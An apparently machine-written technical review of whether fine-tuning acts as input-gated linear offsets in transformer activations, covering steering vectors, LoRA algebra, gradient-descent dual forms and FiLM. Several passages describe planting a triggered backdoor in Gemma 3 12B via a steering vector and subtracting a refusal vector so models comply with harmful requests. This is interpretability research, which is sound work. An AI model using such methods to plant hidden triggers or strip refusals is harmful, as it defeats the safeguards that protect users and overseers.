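# Do fine-tuned behaviors act as input-gated linear offsets inside a neural network?

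## The claim, its terms and how it can be tested

Fine-tuning means training a neural network further, on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, to give it a new behavior. Developers use it to turn a general language model into a chat assistant, and safety researchers sometimes use it to plant a fault on purpose. The training changes the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes. Yet researchers can often produce much the same change in behavior without changing the weights, by adding one fixed list of numbers to the network's internal state while it runs. This suggests that, for many behaviors, the effect of fine-tuning may amount to adding a fixed direction to that state, with a strength that depends on the input. If so, researchers could locate a trained behavior, measure it and perhaps remove it, and they could hope to predict whether it will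 spread beyond the situations it was trained on.

### Tokens, activations and offsets

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. Most current models are transformers, built as a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, called the token's activation. Llama 2 7B, a small model common in this research, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

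Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens. It computes a "query" for the current token, compares it with a "key" for each earlier token, and mixes in those tokens' "values" in proportion to the match. The MLP processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) defines this stream as the sum of these outputs. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, a vector inserted at a middle layer can influence everything computed after it.

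Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. The rank of the correction is the number of directions it can write; ranks between 8 and 64 are common. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, place both methods beside a third way of adapting a model, steering, which leaves the weights alone and changes the activations during use. In its simplest form,

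h' = h + v

where h is the activation at some layer and v is the steering vector, usually with a multiplier for its strength.

There are two common ways to get v. One is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations in each set and subtract one average from the other. Cheng and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Adding this mean-difference vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones. The other way is to train v by gradient descent.

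Any fine-tune also has a true offset, which *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as the activation in the fine-tuned model minus the activation in the base model on the same input. Because this difference exists whatever the mechanism, its existence doesn't show how the fine-tune works. The dispute is over the offset's shape and how that shape varies from one input to the next.

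### The claim and its rivals

The claim is that the true offset has the form

h' = h + g(x)v

where x is the text so far, v is a direction that never changes, and g(x) is a single number, the gate. Some networks have gates of this sort by design, such as FiLM layers, which scale and shift features by amounts computed from a second input. For an ordinary fine-tuned model it is an empirical question. The possible answers, from the simplest to the most complex, make different predictions about prompts unlike the training data:

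- A constant offset, h' = h + v. The push towards the trained behavior should be present on every prompt, however remote from the training data.
- One gated offset, h' = h + g(x)v. An unfamiliar prompt should get more or less of the same push, or none, depending on what the gate responds to.
- Several gated offsets, h' = h + g₁(x)v₁ + g₂(x)v₂ and so on. The parts of the trained behavior can come apart, so that a new prompt gets some of them without the others, or a mixture absent from the training examples.
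- Rerouting or new computation. Fine-tuning has changed which tokens pass information to which, or has built a calculation that the base model lacked, and no general prediction follows until somebody works out the mechanism.

*MetaSteer* (2026), which applies low-rank changes to the attention matrices, illustrates rerouting. The weight changes are the same in every context, but the resulting change in attention varies because the altered queries and keys interact with different surrounding text.

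Each form of the claim includes the simpler ones as special cases, so the more complex forms are easier to satisfy. A sum of gated offsets can reproduce any change at a given layer if it uses as many directions as an activation has numbers, so that form is informative only when the directions are few. A constant offset, the simplest form, can always be used as an approximation. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) treats a small weight change as an offset that depends on the input, then averages it over many prompts to get a single vector. The paper proves a bound on the averaging error, which shrinks as the offset varies less with the activation. The accuracy of the approximation for a real fine-tune has to be measured.

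### Where a gate can sit

The formula describes one layer, but people observe behavior at the output. The computation between them can make the offset's effect depend on the input even when g is constant, so a gate can be in three different places.

The gate can be in the weight change itself. A LoRA correction multiplies the incoming activation, so the offset it adds can be large for some inputs and close to zero for others. Fine-tuning has learned a gate in the strict sense only in this case.

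The gate can also be in the frozen layers downstream. Even if the fine-tune adds the same vector everywhere, its effect can depend on the input because later layers are nonlinear. A vector that promotes refusal may turn a borderline request into a refusal while leaving a question about cooking unaffected. Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence on how such a vector affects the output. While steering refusal in three models, they held all the attention scores at their unsteered values, so the vector could not change which tokens attended to which. Steering lost only 8.83% of its performance, so most of the effect passed through the MLPs and the content that attention carries. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports a similar route for a vector trained into the penultimate layer of a mathematics model. That vector acted on the last MLP and directly on the output probabilities, though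 there is little attention left to use so close to the end of the network.

The remaining place where gating can occur is attention, because an offset added to a token's representation also changes that token's query. *DISCO* (2025) proves that adding a constant vector to the queries shifts attention towards tokens whose keys have a larger inner product with that vector. If a particular word in the prompt has such a key, the offset draws in more information from that word. A constant offset can therefore trigger a behavior only when the word is present, without any change to the learned attention weights.

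This seems to happen in practice. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a steering vector to give the model Gemma 3 12B a backdoor, so that it would choose risky options when the input contained a certain feature (the trigger) and safe options otherwise. They added the same vector to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. Accuracy on unseen examples of the same kind was close to 100%. The backdoor stopped working when they restored the last token's queries to their unsteered values at all layers. This suggests that attention controls whether the behavior is switched on, though they call the evidence preliminary.

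A constant offset and a frozen network can together produce a model that misbehaves only when it sees a trigger, so conditional behavior alone does not show that fine-tuning learned a gate in the new weights. Showing that requires measuring the offset with and without the trigger. The refusal and backdoor results do not conflict. Refusal steering hardly needs the attention pattern to change, while the backdoor apparently does need it to, so the location of the gate may well differ between behaviors.

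### Five tests

The most direct test is to compute the true offset at many tokens and check whether the offsets point in the same direction. The cosine similarity of two offsets is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues took 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the 780 pairs of offsets had a cosine similarity with an absolute value close to 1. Such a result is strong evidence against several gated offsets at that layer. It cannot distinguish a constant offset from a gated one, because cosine similarity ignores length and taking absolute values hides any change of sign.

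A low cosine between vectors from separate training runs or extraction methods is weak evidence that they work through different mechanisms. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) points out that some directions in activation space have, to first order, no effect on the output. Adding one of them to v therefore changes its direction but, to first order, not its effect. The paper's experiments are less convincing than its algebra. In one comparison, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had statistically similar effects on the text, but that would also happen if neither vector had much effect. Cheng and colleagues offer firmer support. They found that refusal vectors from three methods had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another but acted through largely interchangeable sets of connections.

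A sufficiency test checks whether a vector can replace the fine-tune. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) describes a typical procedure, which subtracts the base model's activations from those of the LoRA model over the last 20 tokens, extracts the main direction of the differences, and adds it to the base model. If the behavior appears, an offset is enough to produce it, but the fine-tuned model may produce it another way. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested vectors that make a model perform a task such as translating English into Spanish. They compared each vector with the natural change in activation between prompts that demonstrate the task correctly and prompts with the answers shuffled. The effective vectors were 26 times as long as that change in a Llama model and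 77 times as long in a Qwen model. When scaled down to the natural size, they had almost no effect. The fairest sufficiency test therefore uses the fine-tune's own offset at its original size.

To test whether v is necessary for the fine-tuned behavior, one can remove each activation's component along v (direction ablation) and check whether the behavior disappears. *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* applies both tests to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that gave broadly harmful answers 18.8% of the time after training on bad medical advice. The procedure computes a mean-difference vector at each of the model's 48 layers, adds it to the original chat model to induce the behavior, and ablates it to suppress the behavior. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes that ablation can be written as adding a direction with a coefficient that depends on the activation, so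 it is a gated offset too. Ablation also deletes whatever the base model already represented along v, so the behavior may disappear because of that loss rather than the removal of what fine-tuning added.

The most direct test of the claim is whether the gate's value predicts behavior. Projecting the true offset onto v gives g(x) for each prompt, which should be high where the behavior appears and low where it does not. If g stayed flat while the behavior varied between prompts, the variation would probably come from the frozen layers or from attention. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) summarises the nearest published result, in which Nina Panickssery and colleagues found that the cosine between a steering vector and the activation at a token predicts whether the behavior is present there. Because this result uses the whole activation rather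 than the offset, it shows that the direction tracks the behavior but leaves open whether a fine-tune uses it as a gate.

A final test compares a constant vector with an input-dependent update of the same size. Sprocket Lab's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (2025) describes the range of options, from a fixed vector to an offset computed from the activation. If the fixed vector does equally well with the same number of trained parameters at the same layers, the gate adds no measurable benefit. Few published comparisons control for both parameters and layers. Adila and colleagues came within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% of the parameters, but their offsets depended on the input, so the result supports offsets in general and is little evidence for constant ones. Kunda and colleagues report that constant vectors produced the desired writing styles 42.6% of the time,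 against 78.2% for the weight changes they came from. They applied the vectors at one layer and the weight changes at every layer, so the gap reflects the number of layers as well as the type of update. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), LoRA usually matches full fine-tuning where constant vectors fall short, which may be because its update depends on the input or simply because it has more parameters.

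### Why a steering vector can fail

Steering vectors are less dependable than their average effects suggest. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested mean-difference vectors on 40 multiple-choice datasets with two chat models. The effect varied widely between inputs. In several datasets, the vector pushed the model away from the desired answer on almost half the inputs, and some behaviors hardly changed at all. Part of the variation came from the answer labels. A vector might work better when the desired answer was labeled "A" than when it was labeled "B", even though the data used to build it were balanced.

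Braun repeated the exercise on 36 such datasets with Llama 2 7B and found that about a third of samples moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Vectors were most reliable where the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions and the positive and negative examples separated cleanly along the vector.

Braun lists several possible explanations for these failures. The vector may be too weak or too strong for a given prompt, or it may push activations into a region that the later layers never received in training. These are faults in a particular intervention, and a better choice of strength or layer might fix them. A single added direction may also be too simple to capture the behavior, or the relevant direction may change with the context. Either would count against a gated offset for that behavior. Most recorded failures involve vectors built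 from contrasting prompts, which need not resemble the offset that a fine-tune would produce. A failure is much stronger evidence against the claim when the vector is the fine-tune's own offset, or one trained on the same data, and the experimenters have tried a reasonable range of strengths and layers.

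## What a change of weights does to a network's activations

A weight matrix W turns an incoming activation x, which depends on the text so far, into an output Wx. If training changes the matrix to W + ΔW, its output on the same activation changes by ΔWx. This product is the offset that the changed matrix adds, and because it contains x, it almost always varies from one input to the next. Whether the offset keeps to one direction while its strength varies depends on the rank of ΔW, the training data and which matrix the training changed.

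### Rank-one changes

The smallest LoRA correction has rank one. Its two thin matrices are then single vectors, a and b, and the correction is ΔW = baᵀ, where aᵀ is the vector a as a row. Multiplying by x gives

ΔWx = b(aᵀx) = (a·x)b

The layer adds the direction b multiplied by a·x, the dot product of a and the input x. For example, if a = (1, −1), the layer adds 2b for the input (3, 1), −2b for (1, 3) and nothing for (2, 2).

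This is the formula for a gated offset, with v = b and g = a·x. A rank-one LoRA is therefore a gated offset by construction, at least at the output of the matrix it modifies, so finding one there is not evidence about fine-tuning. A LoRA of rank r adds r such terms, (a₁·x)b₁ + … + (aᵣ·x)bᵣ, and full fine-tuning can use as many directions as the matrix has dimensions. The claim can be tested only on these higher-rank changes, because only they could fail to reduce to one gated direction.

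Even a rank-two weight change may not reduce to a single vector. The LessWrong post *unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* describes 48 rank-two LoRAs, one for each layer of a model, trained with a reward for unusual answers. About a quarter of them each corresponded to a single interpretable vector, which the author could recover from mean activation differences. Some of the others produced a recognisable behavior but did not reduce to a clean vector. Because the training rewarded novelty rather than a particular behavior, the proportion may be quite different for an ordinary fine-tune.

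The gate in a rank-one change is linear. It doubles when the input doubles, changes sign when the input does, and has no threshold, so a sharp switch needs a nonlinearity somewhere else in the network. The gate may also hardly vary. If every activation contains a large component that is nearly the same on all inputs, the vector a can line up with that component, and the LoRA then behaves like a constant steering vector. *KiRA* (2026), which studies adapters that use a different number of directions for different inputs, makes the related prediction that an input-dependent gate should do no better than a constant one where inputs differ little in the rank they need. The gate in the formula therefore matters only if a·x differs between the prompts of interest, which has to be measured.

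### The separate roles of the two LoRA matrices

For a LoRA of any rank, the vectors a₁ to aᵣ are the rows of the matrix A, and the vectors b₁ to bᵣ are the columns of the matrix B. A sets the strength of each direction in B. In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) looked for this separation of strength and direction in trained models.

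The TOPL method trains a model to judge text in order to improve how it writes. It first trains a rank-four LoRA, with a small classifier on top, to label each token as faithful or corrupted in summaries that contain deliberate factual errors. It then discards the classifier, keeps the LoRA and has the model write its own summaries. On 11 datasets unlike the training data, Qwen3-8B reached an average factuality score of 0.871 with TOPL, against 0.853 after ordinary fine-tuning.

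To examine A, they projected the model's activations onto A's rows and measured how well the projections separated faithful tokens from corrupted ones. TOPL had an AUROC of 0.754 and ordinary fine-tuning 0.627, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. To examine B, they took the average difference between faithful and corrupted tokens in the projected space, mapped it through B and added the result to the activations in varying amounts. As the amount went from negative to positive, the TOPL model's factuality rose and then fell. The ordinary fine-tune responded much more weakly.

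Finding a classifier in A is unsurprising when the training objective was classification. The ordinary fine-tune is more relevant to the claim, and both roles were faint there. But the test covered only one distinction between tokens, and the gates of an ordinary fine-tune may well respond to something else. With direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and with a version of TOPL that labels whole summaries, A separated the tokens poorly, but adding B's directions still had a clear effect on factuality. That fits a constant offset better than one that a token's correctness switches on. The intervention added a fixed vector, so it shows that B's directions can change factuality but not whether A determines when they do.

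### What gradient descent writes into a layer

The designer of a LoRA chooses its rank in advance, which limits the rank of the weight change. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, but gradient descent still gives its weight changes a particular form.

Take one linear layer with output y = Wx. When the network processes training example t, the layer receives an input xₜ. Backpropagation then works out dₜ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is dₜxₜᵀ. A step with learning rate η therefore changes W by −ηdₜxₜᵀ. Write eₜ for −ηdₜ, the direction in which the output should move to reduce the loss on that example. After T examples, the total change is

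ΔW = e₁xᵀ₁ + e₂xᵀ₂ + … + e_Txᵀ_T

and on a new input x the layer's output moves by

ΔWx = (x₁·x)e₁ + (x₂·x)e₂ + … + (x_T·x)e_T

Each training example contributes its own direction eₜ, with a gate xₜ·x that measures how similar the new input is to that example's input. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, state this result for the layers of modern networks and trace the mathematics to 1964 work on perceptrons. They note that an input at right angles to every training input gets no offset.

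The sum can have as many directions as there are examples, but it collapses if all the examples ask for the same correction. Suppose every eₜ is a multiple cₜ of one direction v. Then

ΔWx = (a·x)v, where a = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_Tx_T

In that case, full fine-tuning would produce a rank-one change even without a rank constraint, and the gate would measure how closely an input resembles a weighted average of the training inputs. This is a reason to expect a gated offset from a narrow dataset, where every example trains much the same behavior. Training on a dataset that covers many unrelated behaviors should require many directions.

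Irie and colleagues found that the similarities alone, without the directions eₜ, often predicted a network's output. They trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits and stored all 384,000 inputs that each layer received during training. For each test image, they added up the similarities to the training examples of each digit. When the classifier was right, the digit with the largest total matched its answer 75% of the time in the first layer and 85% in the last. When it was wrong, the digit with the largest total in the last layer matched its mistaken answer 60% of the time and the true digit only 21%.

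After further training on pictures of clothing, a digit classifier's accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. Digit images had large dot products with the clothing examples, so corrections learned from clothing also changed the model's outputs for digits. The model classified one clear "1" as a "3", the label for dresses in the clothing dataset. The same effect was more benign in a small language model, where the training passages most similar to a sentence about a warship were about other warships.

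The sum is exact for plain gradient descent without weight decay. Weight decay shrinks the whole matrix slightly at every step, so the contributions of older examples shrink, and so do the pretrained weights. A sum over fine-tuning examples cannot represent the change to the pretrained weights.

Under Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, the sum is only approximate, because Adam rescales each weight's step using its past gradients. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) shows that early in training Adam behaves much like a rule that keeps only the sign of each gradient. For a single example, the signs of dₜxₜᵀ still form a product of two vectors, so the example still contributes one gated direction, but its gate is sign(xₜ)·x instead of xₜ·x. This fails for a batch of examples, because the sign of a sum is not the sum of the signs.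 The paper also cites a result that no fixed similarity function describes Adam in general when batches are large.

The sum also describes only one layer, and the inputs to that layer change as training alters the layers before it. For a whole network, the corresponding approximation compares two examples by the dot product of their gradients with respect to all the weights. Malladi and colleagues found that this approximation often described fine-tuning well on 14 language tasks, provided they phrased each task as filling in a missing word. Those were classification tasks with few training examples, which is quite different from training a chat model to give harmful advice.

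### A numerical example

The sum predicts whether a trained behavior stays narrow. Suppose every activation has the form m + u, where m is common to all text and u is specific to one domain, such as medicine or cookery. Let m·m = 4, and let each u have length 1 and be perpendicular to m and to the u of every other domain. The dot product of two activations is then 4 + 1 = 5 if their inputs come from the same domain and 4 if they don't.

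Now suppose a network is trained on harmful examples from one domain, which have a total weight of 1 and all push the output along the same direction v. The gate is 5 inside that domain and 4 everywhere else. Because all text shares m, the push is four fifths as strong in domains that weren't in the training data as it is in the trained domain.

Adding benign examples from a second domain that push along −v with the same total weight makes the gate 5 − 4 = 1 in the harmful domain, 4 − 5 = −1 in the benign domain, and 4 − 4 = 0 anywhere else. The shared part m cancels, so the gate depends only on the difference between the two domains.

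The benign examples will not affect the weights as strongly at first, however, because an example changes the weights only to the extent that the model gets it wrong. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, gives an equation for this by Ren and Sutherland. To first order, training on one prompt changes the answer to another by an amount that depends on how similar the prompts are and on the current error on the first. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the similarity stays fairly stable during training while the error changes. If the original model already answers benign prompts well, their error is small and they have almost no effect. They begin to counteract the offset only once it also appears on benign prompts and makes the answers worse.

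The benign examples should also stop contributing to the update once the leak is gone, which happens before their weight equals that of the harmful examples. With harmful examples at weight 1 and benign ones at 0.8, the gate is 4 − 4 = 0 on benign inputs, 5 − 3.2 = 1.8 on harmful inputs and 4 − 3.2 = 0.8 elsewhere.

| Training data | Gate in the harmful domain | Gate in the benign domain | Gate elsewhere |
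|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples only | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmful and benign, equal and opposite | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful and benign, until the benign leak is gone | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

In the last row, an untouched domain still gets 44% of the push that the harmful domain gets, down from 80%. More variety in the benign data would reduce this further. The same calculation gives about 9% with ten benign domains instead of one.

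This example is idealized. Real domains overlap, so the leak should be larger in related domains than in remote ones, and harmful examples may not all push in one direction. Later layers can also respond very differently to gates of 4 and 5 if a threshold lies between them. Still, experiments on emergent misalignment and planted triggers can test the example's predictions. Training on harmful data alone should make the harmful behavior spread widely, and adding benign data should limit the spread, but least in domains that the benign data left out.

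### Writing and routing in attention

So far, the offset has been the change in one matrix's output. Most matrices in a transformer do not write directly to the residual stream, and the operations in between can alter the offset before it gets there.

*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, a theoretical paper from 2026, analyzes the effect of weight changes in linear attention, a simplified form of attention in which the weight on each earlier token is the dot product of query and key. It proves that a rank-one change to the value or output matrix shifts the residual stream along a single fixed direction, whatever the data. A rank-one change to the query or key matrix shifts it in a direction that depends on the context.

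A short calculation shows why. Let qᵢ be the current token's query, let kⱼ and cⱼ be the key and value of an earlier token j, and let O be the output matrix. Attention adds O Σⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ)cⱼ to the stream, and a change of baᵀ has the following effects:

- In the output matrix, it adds b multiplied by a number, the dot product of a with the weighted sum of values.
- In the value matrix, it changes each cⱼ by (a·xⱼ)b. The output then moves along Ob, and the other factors only set how far.
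- In the query matrix, it changes qᵢ by (a·xᵢ)b, and the output moves by (a·xᵢ) O Σⱼ(b·kⱼ)cⱼ. This is a mixture of the values that the earlier tokens happen to hold, so a different prompt gives a different direction.
- In the key matrix, it has a similar effect, with a·xⱼ deciding which tokens' values enter the mixture.

The first two are gated offsets in the residual stream, while the last two are rerouting, even though each is a gated offset in the space of queries or keys.

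The paper's experiments agree with the theorem. Value and output changes produced shifts of exactly rank one, while query and key changes produced shifts that spread over more directions, and they had to be larger to affect behavior comparably. When training could change all the attention matrices, routing contributed meaningfully. Its effect did not just add to that of writing, as expected from the formula, which multiplies altered attention weights by altered values.

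Real transformers use softmax attention, which normalises the attention weights, and usually have several heads per layer, each with its own attention weights. Normalisation does not change the conclusion about values and outputs within one layer, because changing either matrix does not affect where that layer attends. With several heads, however, a rank-one change to a value matrix shared by all the heads can write a different direction through each head, and because the heads attend to different tokens, the mixture of directions varies with the input. A rank-one change to the output matrix still writes a single direction. LoRA often modifies all four attention matrices, as in the experiments of Kunda and colleagues, so even a rank-one LoRA need not look like one gated offset in the residual stream.

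### Gated MLPs and the limits of steering

MLPs show the same contrast between matrices. Most recent language models use a gated MLP, in which "gated" means that one part of the layer multiplies another, number by number. With h as the incoming activation, the layer computes

MLP(h) = D(φ(Gh) ⊙ Uh)

where G, U and D are weight matrices, φ is a simple nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Adila and colleagues expand this formula for small changes to the weights. Writing n for φ(Gh) ⊙ Uh, the vector that enters D, the output moves by

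ΔD n + D[(φ′(Gh) ⊙ Uh) ⊙ ΔGh + φ(Gh) ⊙ ΔUh]

Steering the layer's input by Δh instead produces the same two terms in the square brackets, with GΔh and UΔh in place of ΔGh and ΔUh. It produces no counterpart to the first term, which comes from the change to D. A vector added before the MLP therefore cannot in general imitate a change to D, but an offset added after the MLP can.

In the same expansion, a rank-one change to D, the matrix that writes to the residual stream, gives a gated offset. If ΔD = baᵀ, the layer adds (a·n)b, which has a fixed direction. The gate a·n may be sharper than a linear one, because n has already passed through a nonlinearity. If ΔU = baᵀ, the layer adds (a·h)D(φ(Gh) ⊙ b). Here φ(Gh) scales each entry of b by an amount that depends on the input, so the direction varies as well as the strength. The direction also varies for a rank-one change to G, which feeds D as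 U does.

Adila and colleagues also prove that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions. They consider a layer that computes x + WF(x), where x is the copy of the input that skips the MLP and F(x) is a fixed set of features inside the MLP. Neither method can adjust the two terms independently, because fine-tuning W changes only WF(x), and steering after the layer, as they define it, multiplies the whole output by a learned matrix.

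The simplest case has one dimension, with W = 1 and F(x) = x for positive x and 0 otherwise. The original layer has slope 2 for positive inputs and slope 1 for negative ones. Fine-tuning can change only the slope for positive inputs, and steering must keep the two slopes in a ratio of two to one, but using both can produce any pair of slopes. The proof holds F fixed, so its limit on fine-tuning might not hold if the weights inside F are also fine-tuned. The steering in the proof is already more flexible than adding a constant vector.

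Training both methods at once hardly helped at first, though it should help if they do different jobs, because early in training the gradients pushed both towards the same directions. This mildly supports the idea that weight changes and offsets solve a task in similar ways. Adila and colleagues then restricted the two to perpendicular directions, and report gains of up to 3.8 percentage points over either method alone.

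That figure appears to come from one benchmark of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ, on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, where joint training scored 88.5% and a rank-eight LoRA scored 84.7%. The steering adapter alone scored 86.2%, so joint training beat the better of its two parts by 2.3 points. Across all nine combinations of model and task, this gain ranged from −1.1 to 2.3 points and averaged about 0.6. Compared with a rank-16 LoRA, which has slightly more trained parameters, joint training ranged from 5.0 points worse to 0.6 points better. The difference in expressive power is real but had little practical effect on these tasks.

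### How much a constant vector loses

The same paper contains one of the closer comparisons between a constant offset and a gated one. In one version, Adila and colleagues trained a single constant vector at every layer. In another, they trained a rank-one adapter at every layer, which adds one direction with a strength that depends linearly on the activation. On six reasoning and question-answering tasks, accuracy fell short of full fine-tuning by these average amounts:

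| Model | Constant vector at each layer | One gated direction at each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Gemma-3-1B | 4.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |

The gate helped in three of four models. It also roughly doubled the number of trained parameters, which makes the comparison less clear, though both versions trained very few parameters relative to the model's size. Higher-rank adapters narrowed the gap further, and Adila and colleagues revised the remaining gap to between 0.4% and 1.5% in the conference version of the paper. Making the adapters nonlinear added little, so these tasks apparently don't need sharp gates.

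These vectors had the advantage of being trained on the task. Kunda and colleagues instead derived constant vectors from existing fine-tunes, which tests more directly whether a weight change is equivalent to a constant offset. They trained rank-eight LoRAs to make three models answer in elaborate analogies, in bullet points or in archaic, overblown prose. Averaging each LoRA's offset over many prompts removes the input gate, but the method also assumes that the effect of a weight change is proportional to the size of the change, which is a separate source of error.

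They also ran the vectors at every layer, which removes the mismatch in layers that clouded their main comparison. The figures give the percentage of answers that showed the desired style, averaged over the three styles and their combinations:

| Model | Constant vectors, one layer | Constant vectors, all layers | Weight changes, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.4 | 76.4 | 89.4 |
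| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 32.6 | 76.7 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 31.8 | 33.7 | 68.5 |

In Qwen, most of the original gap came from using a vector at only one layer. In the other two models, a large gap remained, and Mistral did worse with vectors at all layers than with a vector at one. The result also depended on the behavior. In Mistral, vectors at all layers produced bullet points 64% of the time, against 91% for the weight changes, but produced analogies only 0.3% of the time, against 78%. A constant vector seems to reproduce formatting much better than a style that the model has to fit to the content of each question. This would be expected if analogies need an offset that changes with the prompt, although the assumption of proportionality could also have failed for analogies.

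Vectors from the fine-tunes still did better than mean-difference vectors, which are computed from contrasting examples. At one layer, mean-difference vectors from the same data produced the desired styles 27.4% of the time on average, about 15 percentage points less than the vectors from the fine-tunes. Tests that use only mean-difference vectors can therefore underestimate how much of a fine-tune's effect an offset could reproduce.

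Researchers can also work with directions in the space of weights instead of activations. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a post on research from the MATS training programme, describes fine-tuning one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, using similar simple questions for both. Subtracting one weight change from the other gives a direction that researchers can add to the model's weights. If each weight change is treated as a sum over training examples, the subtraction should cancel what the two fine-tunes have in common, such as the format of the answers, and reinforce what differs. The result is still a change of weights, so its effect on the activations is still gated by the input.

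The post compares this method with steering vectors on prompts further from the training data. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, steering vectors were surprisingly weak, and the weight direction was better at changing the content of an answer as well as its tone. In tests that pushed models towards unethical choices, steering vectors carried over less well to multiple-choice questions and caused more mismatches between a model's written reasoning and its final answer. A third experiment tried to make a model refuse harmful requests that looked like school mathematics problems, after training had taught it never to refuse ordinary problems of that kind. The weight direction succeeded where a steering vector from the same refusal data failed. The tasks were simple, and the researchers studied only one way of finding steering vectors, so a better vector might narrow the difference.

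These results count against the simplest form of the claim. If only a constant offset mattered, a steering vector should generalize at least as far as a change of weights. In these cases it generalized less far, which suggests that distant prompts need a different direction, or a change in attention, that the weight change provides and the vector does not.

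## FiLM and other networks built with gates

When a network is built with gates, researchers can read the gates' values directly, hold those values fixed or remove the gates, and measure how much performance drops.

### How FiLM works

FiLM, or feature-wise linear modulation, lets one input control how a network processes another. In *FiLM* (2017), Perez, Strub and colleagues used it to answer questions about pictures. Their main test was CLEVR, a dataset of about 700,000 questions about computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. A question might ask how many green objects are the same size as the green metal block. Every answer is one of 28 words.

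The model combines a question network with an image network:

1. The image network turns the picture into 128 feature maps. Each is a 14 × 14 grid of numbers that records how strongly some visual pattern appears at each place.
2. The question network processes the question word by word and ends with a vector of 4,096 numbers that represents the whole question.
3. A linear layer converts this vector into a scale γ and a shift β for each of the 128 feature maps in each of four blocks of the image network, or 1,024 numbers in all.
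4. In each block, the model multiplies every number in a feature map by that map's scale and adds its shift. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, follows.
5. A classifier after the last block picks the answer.

For feature map F_c, the FiLM layer computes

FiLM(F_c) = γ_c F_c + β_c

The question affects the image network only through the scales and shifts. The model answered 97.7% of questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people and 95.5% for the best earlier model without extra supervision. A version with no FiLM layers answered 21.4% correctly.

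A FiLM layer adds the offset (γ_c − 1)F_c + β_c to the original feature map F_c. The shift β_c depends only on the question, so for a given question it is the same at every position in every picture. The term (γ_c − 1)F_c is proportional to the existing activation, so the scale γ_c can amplify a feature map, turn it off or reverse its sign.

### Whether shifts are enough

Perez and colleagues measured the importance of scales and shifts in two ways and got very different results. They first trained new models with only one of the two. The full model answered 97.4% of validation questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points over five runs. Using only shifts, with every scale fixed at 1, lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Using only scales lowered it by 0.5 points, little more than the variation between runs.

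They then took a fully trained model and replaced its shifts with their average over the training set, so that the shifts no longer carried any information about the question. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point. When they did the same to the scales, it fell by 65.4 points.

That left an accuracy of about 32%, less than the 41.8% that a baseline gets from the category of the question alone. Since the shifts still carried information about the question, some of the damage must come from something other than losing that information. In normal use many scales are close to zero, which turns off their feature maps. An average scale turns them back on, and the later layers then receive activations unlike those in training. The 1.5-point difference is therefore a better measure of how much the task needs scaling than the 65.4-point drop, which reflects how heavily this particular model depended on it.

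Shifts can nearly replace scales because of the ReLU that follows. Suppose a feature map has the value 3 on red objects and 1 on orange ones. After the ReLU, a shift of −2 leaves 1 on the red objects and 0 on the orange ones, and a shift of −4 sets the whole map to 0, so an additive offset can act as a gate. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating and exponentially decaying task signals* describes a small network that learned to gate this way when trained on two tasks in alternation. Its additive task signal came to push some units below zero in one task and other units below zero in the other task.

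Later layers add to FiLM's effect. A model with FiLM in only the first of its four blocks still scored 97.3%. In *A Retrospective for "FiLM"*, Perez attributes the method's capacity to the deep network after the FiLM layer, which can turn a simple linear change into a complex one. The same capacity made the model prone to overfitting, and removing weight decay lowered accuracy by roughly 10%.

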